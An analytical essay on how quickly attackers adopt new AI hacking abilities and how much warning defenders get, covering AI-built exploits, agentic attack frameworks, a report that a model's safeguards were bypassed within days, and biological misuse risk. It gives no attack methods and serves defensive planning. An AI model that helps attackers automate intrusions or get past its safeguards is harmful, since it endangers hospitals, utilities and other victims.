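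Defenders had eight months between the finding and the attack, whichever model's launch one counts from. Model A came out one month after the finding and seven months before the attack, while Model B came out six months after the finding and two months before the attack. A later launch therefore gives defenders more time only if it also delays the attack. If Model A's developer had held it back until Christmas, the gang would still have attacked in November with Model B.

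Defenders who wait for a public report of misuse lose the reporting delay:

warning from disclosure = (first use to harmful use) − (reporting delay)

If the harm in question is the first attack, the first term is zero and the warning time is negative. In the invented example, the warning time was minus three months for first use and seven months for mass use.

Either kind of warning helps only if it is longer than the time defenders need to prepare. In the invented case, most companies had closed the holes by 1 June, four months after the report. That was seven months after the first attack but three months before mass use, so if the report prompted the fixes, it gave these companies enough warning of mass use.

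### ChatGPT, ARTEX and Mythos-class models

The table applies the two formulas to three releases. ChatGPT and ARTEX had no published evaluation before launch, so their warning time starts at launch. A negative number means attackers used the capability before the signal appeared.

| | ChatGPT (for hacking) | ARTEX | Mythos-class models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluation to launch | No published evaluation | No published evaluation | Up to 6 weeks to restricted release, up to 15 to general release |
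| Warning from evaluation or launch: first use | 0 to 16 months | 0 to 36 days | Unknown |
| Warning from evaluation or launch: mass use | Over 37 months | At most 4 months | Unknown |
| Warning from disclosure: first use | −14 to +2 months | −67 to −37 days | Unknown |
| Warning from disclosure: mass use | Over 22 months | At most 7 weeks, possibly negative | Unknown |

For ChatGPT, disclosure means the February 2024 reports by OpenAI and Microsoft. The state groups those reports exposed may only have been experimenting. If so, the first real attack with chatbot-written code could have come as late as April 2024, and the reports would have given up to two months' warning.

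The mass-use figures for ChatGPT and ARTEX aren't comparable. ChatGPT's is over 37 months because ordinary criminals on the forums still weren't routinely hacking with AI at the end of 2025. ARTEX's four months is the time until investigators were following a dozen campaigns, a much lower threshold. Nobody has shown that ARTEX has reached routine use among ordinary criminals.

ARTEX's release date is also slightly uncertain. *FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at 'machine speed'* (Greig, 2026) gives August instead of 26 July. If August is right, the first-use lag was at most 30 days instead of 36, which would change very little for defenders.

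The time between disclosure and further attacks matters more. A foreign ministry that started preparing on 7 October, when CrowdStrike published the first report, had ten days before the Chinese group Vapor Panda began its campaign. Google's detailed advice and the FBI's alert came out only after that campaign had reached more than 200 organisations.

But defenders had a warning before ARTEX appeared. On 13 November 2025, Anthropic described a Chinese group's very similar framework. A company that started preparing then had eight to ten months before the first known use of ARTEX, and about a year before the dozen campaigns. The warning was about a method rather than a particular tool, so acting on it took more judgement, but it gave defenders far more time than any warning from ARTEX itself.

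Mythos-class models are the only one of the three cases with a dated run-up to launch. Anthropic hasn't said which day its tests revealed Mythos Preview's hacking ability, but its staff had the model for only six weeks before the April announcement, so the gap between that discovery and the launch was at most six weeks. Anthropic also gave outside testers, including government organisations, access before the announcement, but a hospital that learned about the model from the announcement got no advance warning.

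General release in June didn't give the public the full hacking ability. Fable 5's safeguards passed hacking tasks to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, and Anthropic found that Fable 5 did only about as well as Opus 4.8 on those tasks. Anthropic loosened the safeguards slightly in the next version, Fable 5.1, letting it look for vulnerabilities in source code. For an attacker who couldn't get past the safeguards, the more important date was when a comparable open-weight model arrived, in late August or November. That was between four and a half and nine months after Anthropic learned what Mythos Preview could do.

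Nobody knows how soon attackers used a model of this class. Anthropic found no malicious use of Fable or Mythos in the hacking cases it disrupted up to August 2026. Its only misuse case involving those models was illicit distillation, which means training another model on their answers. That is mildly reassuring, but Anthropic couldn't have seen anyone running GLM-5.3 on their own computers.

### How long defenders need

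A single flaw can be quick to fix. According to *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic's update of 22 May, maintainers took two weeks on average to patch a serious flaw that Mythos Preview had found. By convention, researchers then wait about 45 days before publishing the details, so that users can install the patch. The total is about two months, well under the four and a half months or more that passed before a comparable open-weight model came out.

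Mythos Preview found so many flaws that some maintainers couldn't keep up and asked Anthropic to slow down. The model had scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects and reported 6,202 apparent flaws of high or critical severity. Human experts had checked 1,752 of these and confirmed that 62% were that serious, which suggests about 3,900 serious flaws in all. Anthropic had told maintainers about 530 serious flaws, and they had patched 75.

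Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, found it strange that so few of the flaws had been patched, and complained that Anthropic was asking people to trust its data without releasing the details. Anthropic's explanation was partly that most of the flaws were still within the usual 90 days before disclosure, so it expected many more patches soon. But five months into the project, the security company VulnCheck counted only 202 fixes, or 0.8% of all findings. Only 9.8% of the findings had reached a maintainer.

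The 0.8% figure understates how well maintainers did, because it includes flaws that nobody had told them about. They had fixed about 9% of the findings that had reached them and that Anthropic hadn't withdrawn. But 202 fixes in five months is about 40 a month, and at that rate fixing 3,900 serious flaws would take about eight years. GLM-5.3 was already available to download by the end of those five months, so the warning was much too short for most of these flaws.

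Companies that could fix their own software did far better. Mozilla fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of Firefox while it was testing Mythos Preview. Business customers of another Anthropic tool, which uses a weaker model, patched more than 2,100 in three weeks. Anthropic says this is largely because these businesses were repairing their own code, whereas open-source projects usually depend on volunteers. A few months can therefore be enough time for a browser maker but far too little for a volunteer who maintains a widely used library.

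Legal uncertainty and lack of money can also cause delays. *Asymmetry by Design* points out that unclear rules can discourage organisations from deploying new AI tools for fear of breaking the law. Well-resourced companies have commercial reasons to adopt such tools anyway, but the paper says these are unlikely to make them do so in time. Bernardi and colleagues expect some adaptation to happen by itself, but think that enough of it will take deliberate effort and a lot of money. A hospital with no budget for this work would gain little from extra months of warning.

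### What slow uptake is worth

Slow uptake helps most against harm that depends on the number of attackers, as the harm from fraud and ransomware mostly does. Suppose each of the thousand invented groups whose uptake followed Bass's equation attacks at a steady rate once it has the tool. If defences are ready after 5.3 months, 160 groups will have started, but they will have carried out only about 9% of the attacks that would otherwise have happened in the first year. If defences take 9.1 months, the share rises to about 45%. So a defence that arrives after the first attack can still prevent most of the damage, though its value drops quickly over the next few months.

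Early attempts also tend to go wrong. The attacker JadePuffer never saved the key needed to restore the victim's data, and Claude gave its Chinese users passwords that didn't work. Such mistakes give defenders extra time, since a clumsy attacker is easier to catch and less likely to make money. But JadePuffer's victim still lost its databases, and the next attacker can learn from the published report.

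Early misuse can also show what to defend, which an evaluation often can't. AISI's simulated networks in July had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so the results revealed little about which defences would work. The FBI was much more specific in its alert on ARTEX, a tool it described as especially good at getting in through systems that receive little attention, such as supplier portals, old services and the servers behind mobile apps. The tool's activity is conspicuous enough that it may set off alarms, and security software on individual computers blocked some of its attempts to spread. The agents also searched for Windows computers that lacked a particular security product. A company that reads the alert can learn which systems to check first and why it should protect every machine.

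This knowledge can go out of date quickly. A warning that lists only the traces of one attack may be useless within days against a group that rebuilds its malware automatically, as Anthropic caught a Russian group doing. Advice to put security software on every computer should last longer.

### The zero-day that Google found first

Google Threat Intelligence Group's discovery of the AI-built exploit in May 2026 is the best available example of early misuse giving warning. The group found the exploit before its planned mass use, and the software's maker issued a patch.

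Neither formula fits this case well, because the signal came from investigators catching criminals during their preparations, not from an evaluation or a public report of an attack. Google hasn't published the date of its discovery or the planned date of the attack, so outsiders can't calculate the warning time, though it was evidently long enough for one vendor to fix one flaw. The vendor had that time because the criminals were still preparing. Nobody can tell whether they had been slow to adopt the model, because Google doesn't know which one they used.

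It is also unclear how much the discovery achieved. Google says only that it may have prevented the attack, in *Read our new report on AI-powered threats and our latest defenses*. SiliconANGLE's *Google says criminals used AI to build a working zero-day exploit* (2026) reports that the criminals had made errors that probably interfered with the exploit. If those errors would have stopped the attack anyway, the case is better evidence that early attempts are error-prone than that early detection works. Even then, the patch kept the criminals from correcting their mistakes and trying again on updated systems.

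The case may also have been unusually favourable to defenders. Several criminal groups planned to attack many targets, which gave investigators more chances to notice. A spy who quietly used the same exploit against three companies might never have been caught. Google's report also described the kind of mistake that caused the flaw, so other developers could check their own code for it. That probably protects more people than the patch does, but only if developers read the report and check.

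### Where the warning can fail

The lag could still be of little use if the most capable attackers are the first to use a new ability. They need the least help, and some can steal access to a restricted model. State groups from China were among ARTEX's earliest identified users, which is some evidence for this concern. But JadePuffer's operator was apparently unskilled, and the first known criminal to extort organisations with Claude Code worked alone. Capable attackers could also do a great deal of harm without AI, so some of the harm they do with it would have happened anyway. This makes their early use of AI less worrying for ordinary espionage and extortion, but not for an attack so destructive that even one would be unacceptable.

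Disclosure after the fact is a more general problem. Anthropic's September 2026 report covers activity it had disrupted since December 2025, so some cases may have been published nine months after they were disrupted. Even better reporting can't give warning of the attacks it describes, but it can give warning of later ones. In the same report, Anthropic says that the method it described in November 2025, in which agents carry out most of an attack, had since spread to every class of attacker it investigated. Defenders who acted on the November report were therefore up to nine months ahead of that spread. Reports of experiments can come earlier still. In January 2023, Check Point described criminals trying out ChatGPT, up to fifteen months before the first known malware campaign with chatbot-written code.

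Evaluation results also don't reach everyone who needs them. In April 2025, *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* noted that government testing institutes had no mechanism for tracking or assessing models that companies used only internally. Even public results can come too late. On 1 December 2026, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* reported that these two OpenAI models had broken into a simulated network with strong security controls in every completed run, which an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had never done. OpenAI had already released both models by then, so a company that relied on AISI's announcement got no warning before launch. However, the public versions had safeguards that AISI had switched off for the test.

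Some secrecy is useful, however. If Google had announced the unknown flaw before the vendor had a patch, it would have told other criminals where to look. The vendor needed the private warning, but other defenders could have done little with it at that stage. Secrecy about a model's general ability is harder to justify. A hospital can improve its backups without knowing about any particular flaw, so a general warning could help it while giving attackers very little help.

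The lag may also shrink with each release. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that in November 2025 the institute estimated that the length of hacking tasks models could complete was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months, and two models released in April did much better than either trend. These figures measure what models can do, not how soon attackers use them. But the lag probably will shrink for attackers who can swap a better model into their agent framework.

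Faster progress also means that models improve more while defenders prepare. If task length doubles every 4.7 months, a company that takes a year to prepare for today's models will face models that can complete tasks almost six times as long. Some of its work will still hold up, because a patched flaw stays patched however good the attacker's model is. Defenders can also use newer models than most attackers have. If attackers are five months behind, defenders' models can complete tasks about twice as long as attackers' models can, compared with one and a half times as long under the slower trend. Toner thinks relying on this advantage can work to some extent in some cases, and treats it as one part of a defence.

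There is no good evidence yet that the lag has shrunk for attackers in general. The gap between closed and open-weight models narrowed during 2026, but AISI judged in December that it had stayed about the same since July. Recent cases also tend to look quick because the slow ones haven't come to light. But defenders who assume that future lags will be as long as past ones are taking a risk, because they would learn that the lag had shrunk only after attackers had got faster.

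### Counting the same months twice

Suppose a hospital asks an expert when criminals will start using a new AI ability against hospitals, and she says in about a year. Her estimate probably already allows for criminals being slow to change their methods. If the hospital then adds a five-month uptake lag, it will plan for seventeen months and could finish preparing five months after the first attack.

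To avoid this mistake, the hospital needs to know which event the estimate refers to. The published figures refer to several different ones.

| Estimate | Event at the end of it | What a planner can still add |
|---|---|---|
| AISI: open-weight models trail closed ones by 4 to 7 months | Anyone can download a comparable model | Time attackers need after they get it |
| ThreatDown: Mythos-level models on criminal marketplaces within 6 months | A seller offers the model | Time buyers need to use it |
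| About 27 months from GPT-4's release to APT28's malware | Attackers use the ability against a real target | Nothing for first use, only the time until mass use |

Barry's estimate that open-weight models are six to seven months behind belongs in the first row with AISI's. The two estimates are separate measurements of the same gap, so a planner should compare them rather than add them.

Adding the delays together, even correctly, can overstate the total, because attackers can practise on an older model while they wait for a better one. When two delays happen at the same time, the total is the longer of the two, not their sum.

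Planners can make a similar error by adding the evaluation-to-launch gap to the capability lag, which already includes any time between the first sign of an ability and the launch. For example, adding six weeks of pre-launch testing to a ten-month capability lag counts those six weeks twice, unless the ten months were measured from launch.

### Why an average is a bad deadline

In four of the better-documented hacking cases, the lag from launch to first known attack was just over one month (ARTEX), five months (the extortionist who used Claude Code), under seven months (the Chinese state group) and sixteen months (chatbot-written malware). The average is about seven months, but defenders who took that long to prepare after each launch would have been ready in time in only one of the four cases, the chatbot-written malware.

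The average also depends heavily on the slowest cases. Adding the Arup fraud, which came at least five years after face-swapping software appeared, would raise it to almost eighteen months but would not give anyone more time against ARTEX. Each lag is also an upper limit, because earlier attacks may have gone undetected, so the true average is probably lower.

How far towards the short end a defender should plan depends on what a late defence would cost. Hurrying makes sense when

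chance that the attack comes before a slower plan would finish × loss from the attack > extra cost of hurrying

If hurrying would cost a hospital an extra $50,000 and a successful attack would cost it $2 million, it should hurry if the chance of such an attack is above 2.5%. If hurrying cost $1 million, the chance would have to be above 50%, and a plan based on the typical lag would be reasonable. These numbers are invented, but a serious attack usually costs a victim far more than bringing forward a few basic security measures.

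Defenders still don't need to treat every release as an emergency. Most open-source hacking frameworks have not been linked to any known attack, and any one of them is very unlikely to be used against a particular hospital soon. A hospital that rushed to respond to each one would waste money and probably exhaust its staff. It can instead spend money on measures that work against many tools. In May 2026, Anthropic recommended ordinary measures such as installing patches sooner, requiring a second step at login and keeping detailed logs.

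For Mythos-class models, the shortest estimate of the lag is about nine weeks, from the announcement in April to the release of Fable 5, whose safeguards someone bypassed within days. The longest estimate runs to November, when Kimi K3.1 Pro came out. A hospital can't replace its old scanners and patient-record software in nine weeks, but it can turn on two-factor login, check that its backups work and disconnect the machines it can't patch. It can then use any remaining time for the replacements.

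## Does the record carry over to catastrophic attacks?

Only a small part of the record carries over. It shows how soon thieves, fraudsters and spies used AI in kinds of attack they already made routinely. A catastrophe, such as cutting off a region's power for weeks or starting an epidemic, might need only one capable group that has never tried anything like it. By 5 December 2026, attackers had used AI to break into organisations that run infrastructure and to steal data, but nobody had publicly documented a case of AI shutting down a physical service or of a biological attack carried out with AI's help.

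The slow spread of AI among ordinary criminals doesn't give warning time for catastrophic attacks, because the first attack could be catastrophic even if thousands of others would have taken another year to copy it. Only the delay before the first use matters, and for catastrophic attacks there are almost no first uses to measure.

### What attackers have done to infrastructure with AI

On 5 December, the FBI warned in *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026) that since at least October, attackers had used ARTEX and other agent frameworks against several infrastructure sectors around the world, including government and law enforcement. (An executive order requires the bureau to call AI "super intelligence", according to Skinner's *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government* (2026).) The FBI described largely automated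 attacks, from reconnaissance to data theft. But it named no victims and gave no count, as The Hacker News pointed out in *FBI Warns Hackers Are Using Autonomous AI to Attack Government* (2026). In the campaigns documented so far, people still chose the targets and oversaw the agents.

Four days earlier, the American cybersecurity agency CISA had reported "numerous incidents" involving such frameworks at federal agencies, state and local governments and infrastructure organisations. CISA's *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026) doesn't separate attempted break-ins from successful ones. Greig (2026), in *CISA responding to ‘numerous’ AI attacks on federal, state agencies*, reports that a spokesperson also declined to say how many federal agencies had been breached.

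These warnings make a blackout sound closer than it is, because "infrastructure" includes government offices and banks as well as power stations. The FBI's November alert, reprinted in JC Post's *FBI warning* (2026), had already listed energy and healthcare among the sectors attacked with ARTEX. But copying an electricity company's staff records counts as an attack on the energy sector, even if the attacker never reaches the equipment that supplies power. To cause a blackout, an attacker would usually have to get from the office computers to the separate systems that run the machinery, and then make a change there that cuts the power.

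| What the attacker does | Documented with AI? | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Gets into office computers | Yes | Monterrey's water utility, by February 2026 |
| Steals data | Yes | South Korean financial institutions, autumn 2026 |
| Destroys data | Yes | JadePuffer, June 2026 |
| Gets into industrial controllers | Apparently | Siemens controllers in the United States, August 2026 |
| Disrupts a physical service | No published case | None |

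In the Monterrey intrusion, the attacker broke into a water utility's office systems but tried and failed to breach its control systems, according to the OECD's *AI-Assisted Cyberattack Targets Mexican Water Utility* (2026). For *AI in the Breach*, the industrial-security firm Dragos analysed more than 350 files, mostly malicious scripts written by AI. The same campaign had stolen vast amounts of data from Mexican government organisations.

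The Siemens case looks more like preparation for sabotage. NSA's *Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs* (2026), issued by five American agencies, reports that unnamed attackers were using AI-written scripts, disguised as monitoring tools, to read and change data on the small computers that control pumps and other machinery. The agencies thought the attackers were probably studying targets and testing tools so they could cause disruption later. *U.S. Agencies Warn of Hackers Actively Attacking Siemens S7 PLCs*, from the Center for Infrastructure Security in the Era of AI, also describes mainly reconnaissance and testing, with no confirmed destruction.

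Hackers disrupted American water systems in 2026, but AI isn't known to have played a part. In July, suspected Iranian hackers targeted more than 100 systems, according to CPO Magazine. Some utilities had to run their equipment by hand for long periods and tell customers to boil their water, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported. Staff at two New Jersey utilities also switched to manual operation, but nobody lost service, an official told Cybersecurity Dive. The hackers hardly needed AI, since they picked small utilities whose controllers were on the internet with default passwords. Kurt Gaudette, head of intelligence at Dragos, called this "very low-hanging fruit" in The Philadelphia Inquirer.

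A large outage is also not necessarily an attack. Skinner notes that officials blamed technical faults for most of the outages that had recently hit Microsoft's platforms and several federal agencies.

Laboratory tests suggest that AI can now perform the missing step. *AI Agents Navigate Unfamiliar OT Systems and Move Equipment in Minutes* (Townsend, 2026) describes tests by the consulting firm Booz Allen in which AI models met every objective in eight scenarios. Starting from a foothold at the edge of the network, they reached the industrial controls in just over 16 minutes and moved physical equipment. Six weeks earlier, *Frontier AI helps exploit flaws in tests using key industrial devices* (Jones, 2026) reported that Claude could help hackers plan attacks on controllers used by water utilities.

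If the ability dates from about then, attackers had only had two or three months to use it by early December. Most first-use lags in the record are longer than that, so the lack of an AI-run blackout so far is very weak evidence that attackers will be slow.

CISA says that agent frameworks bring speed and scale rather than new techniques. That may be mildly reassuring for a bank, but I think it's less so for water and power, where the severity of a disaster depends partly on how many systems fail at once. A town can run one pumping station by hand for a week. If several hundred utilities lost their controls on the same day, there might not be enough engineers to help them all, even if the attackers had used only default passwords.

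### Access that a state hasn't used yet

Criminals who break into a network usually have to use their access soon because they need the money, but a state can wait. Sabotage reveals that the state had access, gives the victim a reason to fix the hole and may start a war, so the access can be most valuable while it is secret. The delay between a new AI capability and a state's destructive attack therefore includes both the time the state took to adopt the capability and the time it chose to hold back, and outsiders can't tell how long each lasted.

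States prepared attacks and held them in reserve before they had useful AI. In February 2024, American agencies reported that the Chinese group Volt Typhoon had kept access to some infrastructure organisations' networks for at least five years, apparently so that it could disrupt them in a future conflict. No blackout has followed, so a researcher who dated China's ability from the first blackout would not yet have recorded it.

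Iran's attacks suggest that politics can affect the timing of attacks more than technology does. Hackers affiliated with Iran's Revolutionary Guard claimed an attack on a controller at a water station in Aliquippa, Pennsylvania, in late 2023. The war between Iran and the United States began on 28 February 2026, and an Iranian-affiliated group had been disrupting controllers since at least March, according to the federal advisory quoted in Security Affairs' *Iran-Linked Actors Breach Are Targeting US Water and Energy Control Systems*. The hackers had known how to attack such equipment for more than two years, and the situation had changed mainly because a war had started.

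The Siemens advisory may be a rare view of this kind of waiting while it happens. Brian Proctor, who runs a company that tests industrial systems, called the activity "the first half of an effects operation" in an interview for *NSA, FBI warns of hackers using AI-generated tools in attacks* (Greig, 2026). He thought the second half would require few resources. But the agencies didn't identify the attackers, who could be criminals planning extortion or a group that never intends to go further.

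The lack of a visible attack doesn't show whether states have adopted AI for sabotage. Hidden preparation could explain any absence of attacks, so that explanation is credible only where there is some trace of preparation, as there is on the Siemens controllers.

Even capable states sometimes fail when they stop waiting and attack. In the last week of December 2025, somebody attacked Poland's energy system with data-wiping malware. ESET attributed the attack to the Russian group Sandworm with medium confidence, and knew of no resulting disruption.

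### Real attempts at biological misuse

For biology, the public evidence is almost entirely about what models might make possible. Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 with stricter safeguards because it couldn't rule out that the model would significantly help people with basic technical training to make biological or chemical weapons. OpenAI took similar precautions that July with its ChatGPT agent. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that several developers did the same in 2025, and that it remains hard to judge how much material obstacles still hold people back. These statements don't include a date on which anyone tried to use a model this way.

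Some violent people consult chatbots. Police said that the man who blew up a truck outside a Las Vegas hotel on 1 January 2025, 25 months after ChatGPT's launch, had asked it about explosives. He could buy what he needed legally, but a biological attacker has to obtain a dangerous organism or toxin, produce enough of it without killing himself, keep it effective and spread it. The attacker can get instructions from a model, but somebody has to carry them out and notice when something has gone wrong. Much of that skill is tacit, meaning that people learn it by practice and can't easily write it down.

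*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) tested this with 153 novices in a real laboratory. Over eight weeks they attempted tasks that resemble steps in producing a virus, some with language models and the rest with only the internet. In the group with models, 5.2% completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6% in the internet-only group, which is not a meaningful difference. The group with models did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks. A later analysis estimated its success on a typical task at about 1.4 times that of the internet-only group, with an uncertainty range that included no advantage.

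That is fairly good evidence that hands-on work still stopped most beginners in mid-2025. Models have improved enormously since then, so it is much weaker evidence about December 2026. It also doesn't cover trained microbiologists who need help with only one step.

The lag can't be estimated from a record with no attacks. Suppose AI has been good enough to help since Opus 4 came out, about eighteen months ago, and that successful attacks would happen at random once a year on average. The chance of having seen none by now would be e^(−1.54), or about one in five. At two attacks a year, it would be about one in twenty. Eighteen months without a successful attack therefore rules out only very frequent attacks. If each attack took a year or two to prepare, it rules out even less, since the first plotters could still be preparing.

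Governments may also know of attempts they haven't disclosed. For example, police who arrest someone with a home laboratory have good reasons not to publish the suspect's chatbot conversations.

### Aum Shinrikyo

The best-studied case of a group trying to adopt biological weapons is Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult with plenty of money, its own laboratories and several trained scientists. From 1990 it tried repeatedly to spread botulinum toxin, and later anthrax, in and around Tokyo. As far as anyone knows, these attacks made nobody ill. The anthrax it released in 1993 was a harmless vaccine strain.

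The cult had more success with chemical weapons. It killed eight people with the nerve agent sarin in the city of Matsumoto in June 1994, and more than a dozen on the Tokyo subway the following March. But the subway attack killed far fewer people than its planners could have hoped. The basic science behind both chemical and biological weapons was decades old, so the capability lag was decades long for sarin, and it never ended for biological weapons.

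Danzig and colleagues (2011), who interviewed imprisoned members for *Aum Shinrikyo*, found that the cult's strict hierarchy made it easy to start these programmes but distorted how members developed and judged them. People who fear their leader are unlikely to tell him that a weapon doesn't work. AI wouldn't have fixed that, although a good model might have helped members find some of the technical mistakes.

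Aum was one unusual cult in the 1990s, so its case can't establish how long a different group would take with AI. The police also left it alone for years, which gave it many chances, and a group under closer watch might have failed sooner. The anthrax letters of 2001 killed five Americans, and the FBI concluded that a scientist at an army laboratory had sent them on his own, though he died before he could stand trial. If the FBI was right, somebody who already had the skill and the material could carry out an attack without Aum's large organisation or years of trial and error.

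### Would rare attackers be slower or quicker?

Two guesses about rare attackers pull in opposite directions. They may be slower because they lack skill, or quicker because they don't have to wait for a market or for anyone to go first. A small calculation shows why both can be true:

average wait for the first attack = 1 ÷ (number of groups × each group's monthly chance of attacking)

In the earlier invented example, a thousand groups with a 1% chance each per month would produce a first attack in about three days. Five groups with the same chance would take twenty months, but if they were well prepared and had a 20% chance each, they would take one month. The record of common crime is some help in estimating the chance for the thousand groups, but almost no help for the five, because their chance depends on whether they want to cause a catastrophe as well as on whether they can.

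The argument that attackers lack the skill is strongest in biology, for the reasons Aum and the laboratory trial suggest. It is getting weaker in hacking, where Claude partly made up for the Monterrey attacker's ignorance of control systems, and the agencies behind the Siemens advisory thought AI had dramatically reduced the expertise and time needed to write such tools. Neither case ended in damage, though, and an attacker who can write a working script may still not know which change would wreck a pump. The argument also doesn't apply to states that already have the skill.

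Rare attackers could be quicker because they don't have to wait for a market to develop. The Chinese group that Anthropic caught in September 2025, for example, didn't need a seller or imitators. But an attacker who shares nothing with others also can't learn from them. A ransomware gang can fail against fifty companies and use what it learned on the next one, while somebody planning a single enormous attack can't rehearse it on real targets without risking discovery. He also needs that attack to work, so he may wait for a more reliable model when a thief wouldn't.

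I therefore expect biological attackers without training to be much slower than the hackers in the record, and prepared states to get access as quickly as any of those hackers. How soon such a state would do damage depends mainly on its intentions, which we can't learn by studying criminal forums.

### Forecasts of severe hacking

Some people expect the wait to be short. Mowshowitz (2026) wrote in *The Hackening* on 23 October that many people at a small conference the week before had predicted AI would make the internet "a severely hostile place" within six to twelve months, or between about April and October 2027. Some worried that people would have to assume hackers controlled any phone connected to the internet, and several recommended preparing for interruptions to power, water and supplies. Joshua Achiam, formerly of OpenAI, asked whether there would be internet lockdowns in a couple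 of months.

Mowshowitz's main example of things already getting worse was a critical flaw in PHP, the software behind a large share of websites. Researchers using OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had found the flaw, which let an attacker take over the computer running a site. The fix came out on 21 October, but Amazon reported that attackers had been exploiting the flaw as early as the 17th. Those attackers may not have needed AI to find it, since it had been in PHP for 14 years and somebody had noticed it in 2024 without realising how serious it was. The Internet Archive went offline, used Claude to repair its older versions of PHP, and was back within about a day.

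PHP shows that attackers can beat defenders to a serious flaw, but not that a catastrophe will follow on the conference's timetable. Mowshowitz gives no probabilities for the predictions, and people at one small conference may have persuaded each other. "Severely hostile" is also so vague that both sides could claim in October 2027 to have been right. An open letter with more than 100 signatories, described in CBS News' *OpenAI, Anthropic, tech leaders warn of "limited window"*, was similarly vague in warning that hospitals and other organisations had only a short time to prepare. ThreatDown's forecast about criminal marketplaces is easier to check because it named an event and a deadline.

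Mowshowitz tells readers not to panic or cancel their travel plans. He recommends some basic preparation and better personal security because they offer protection for little effort. That advice would be sensible even if the forecast were several years early.
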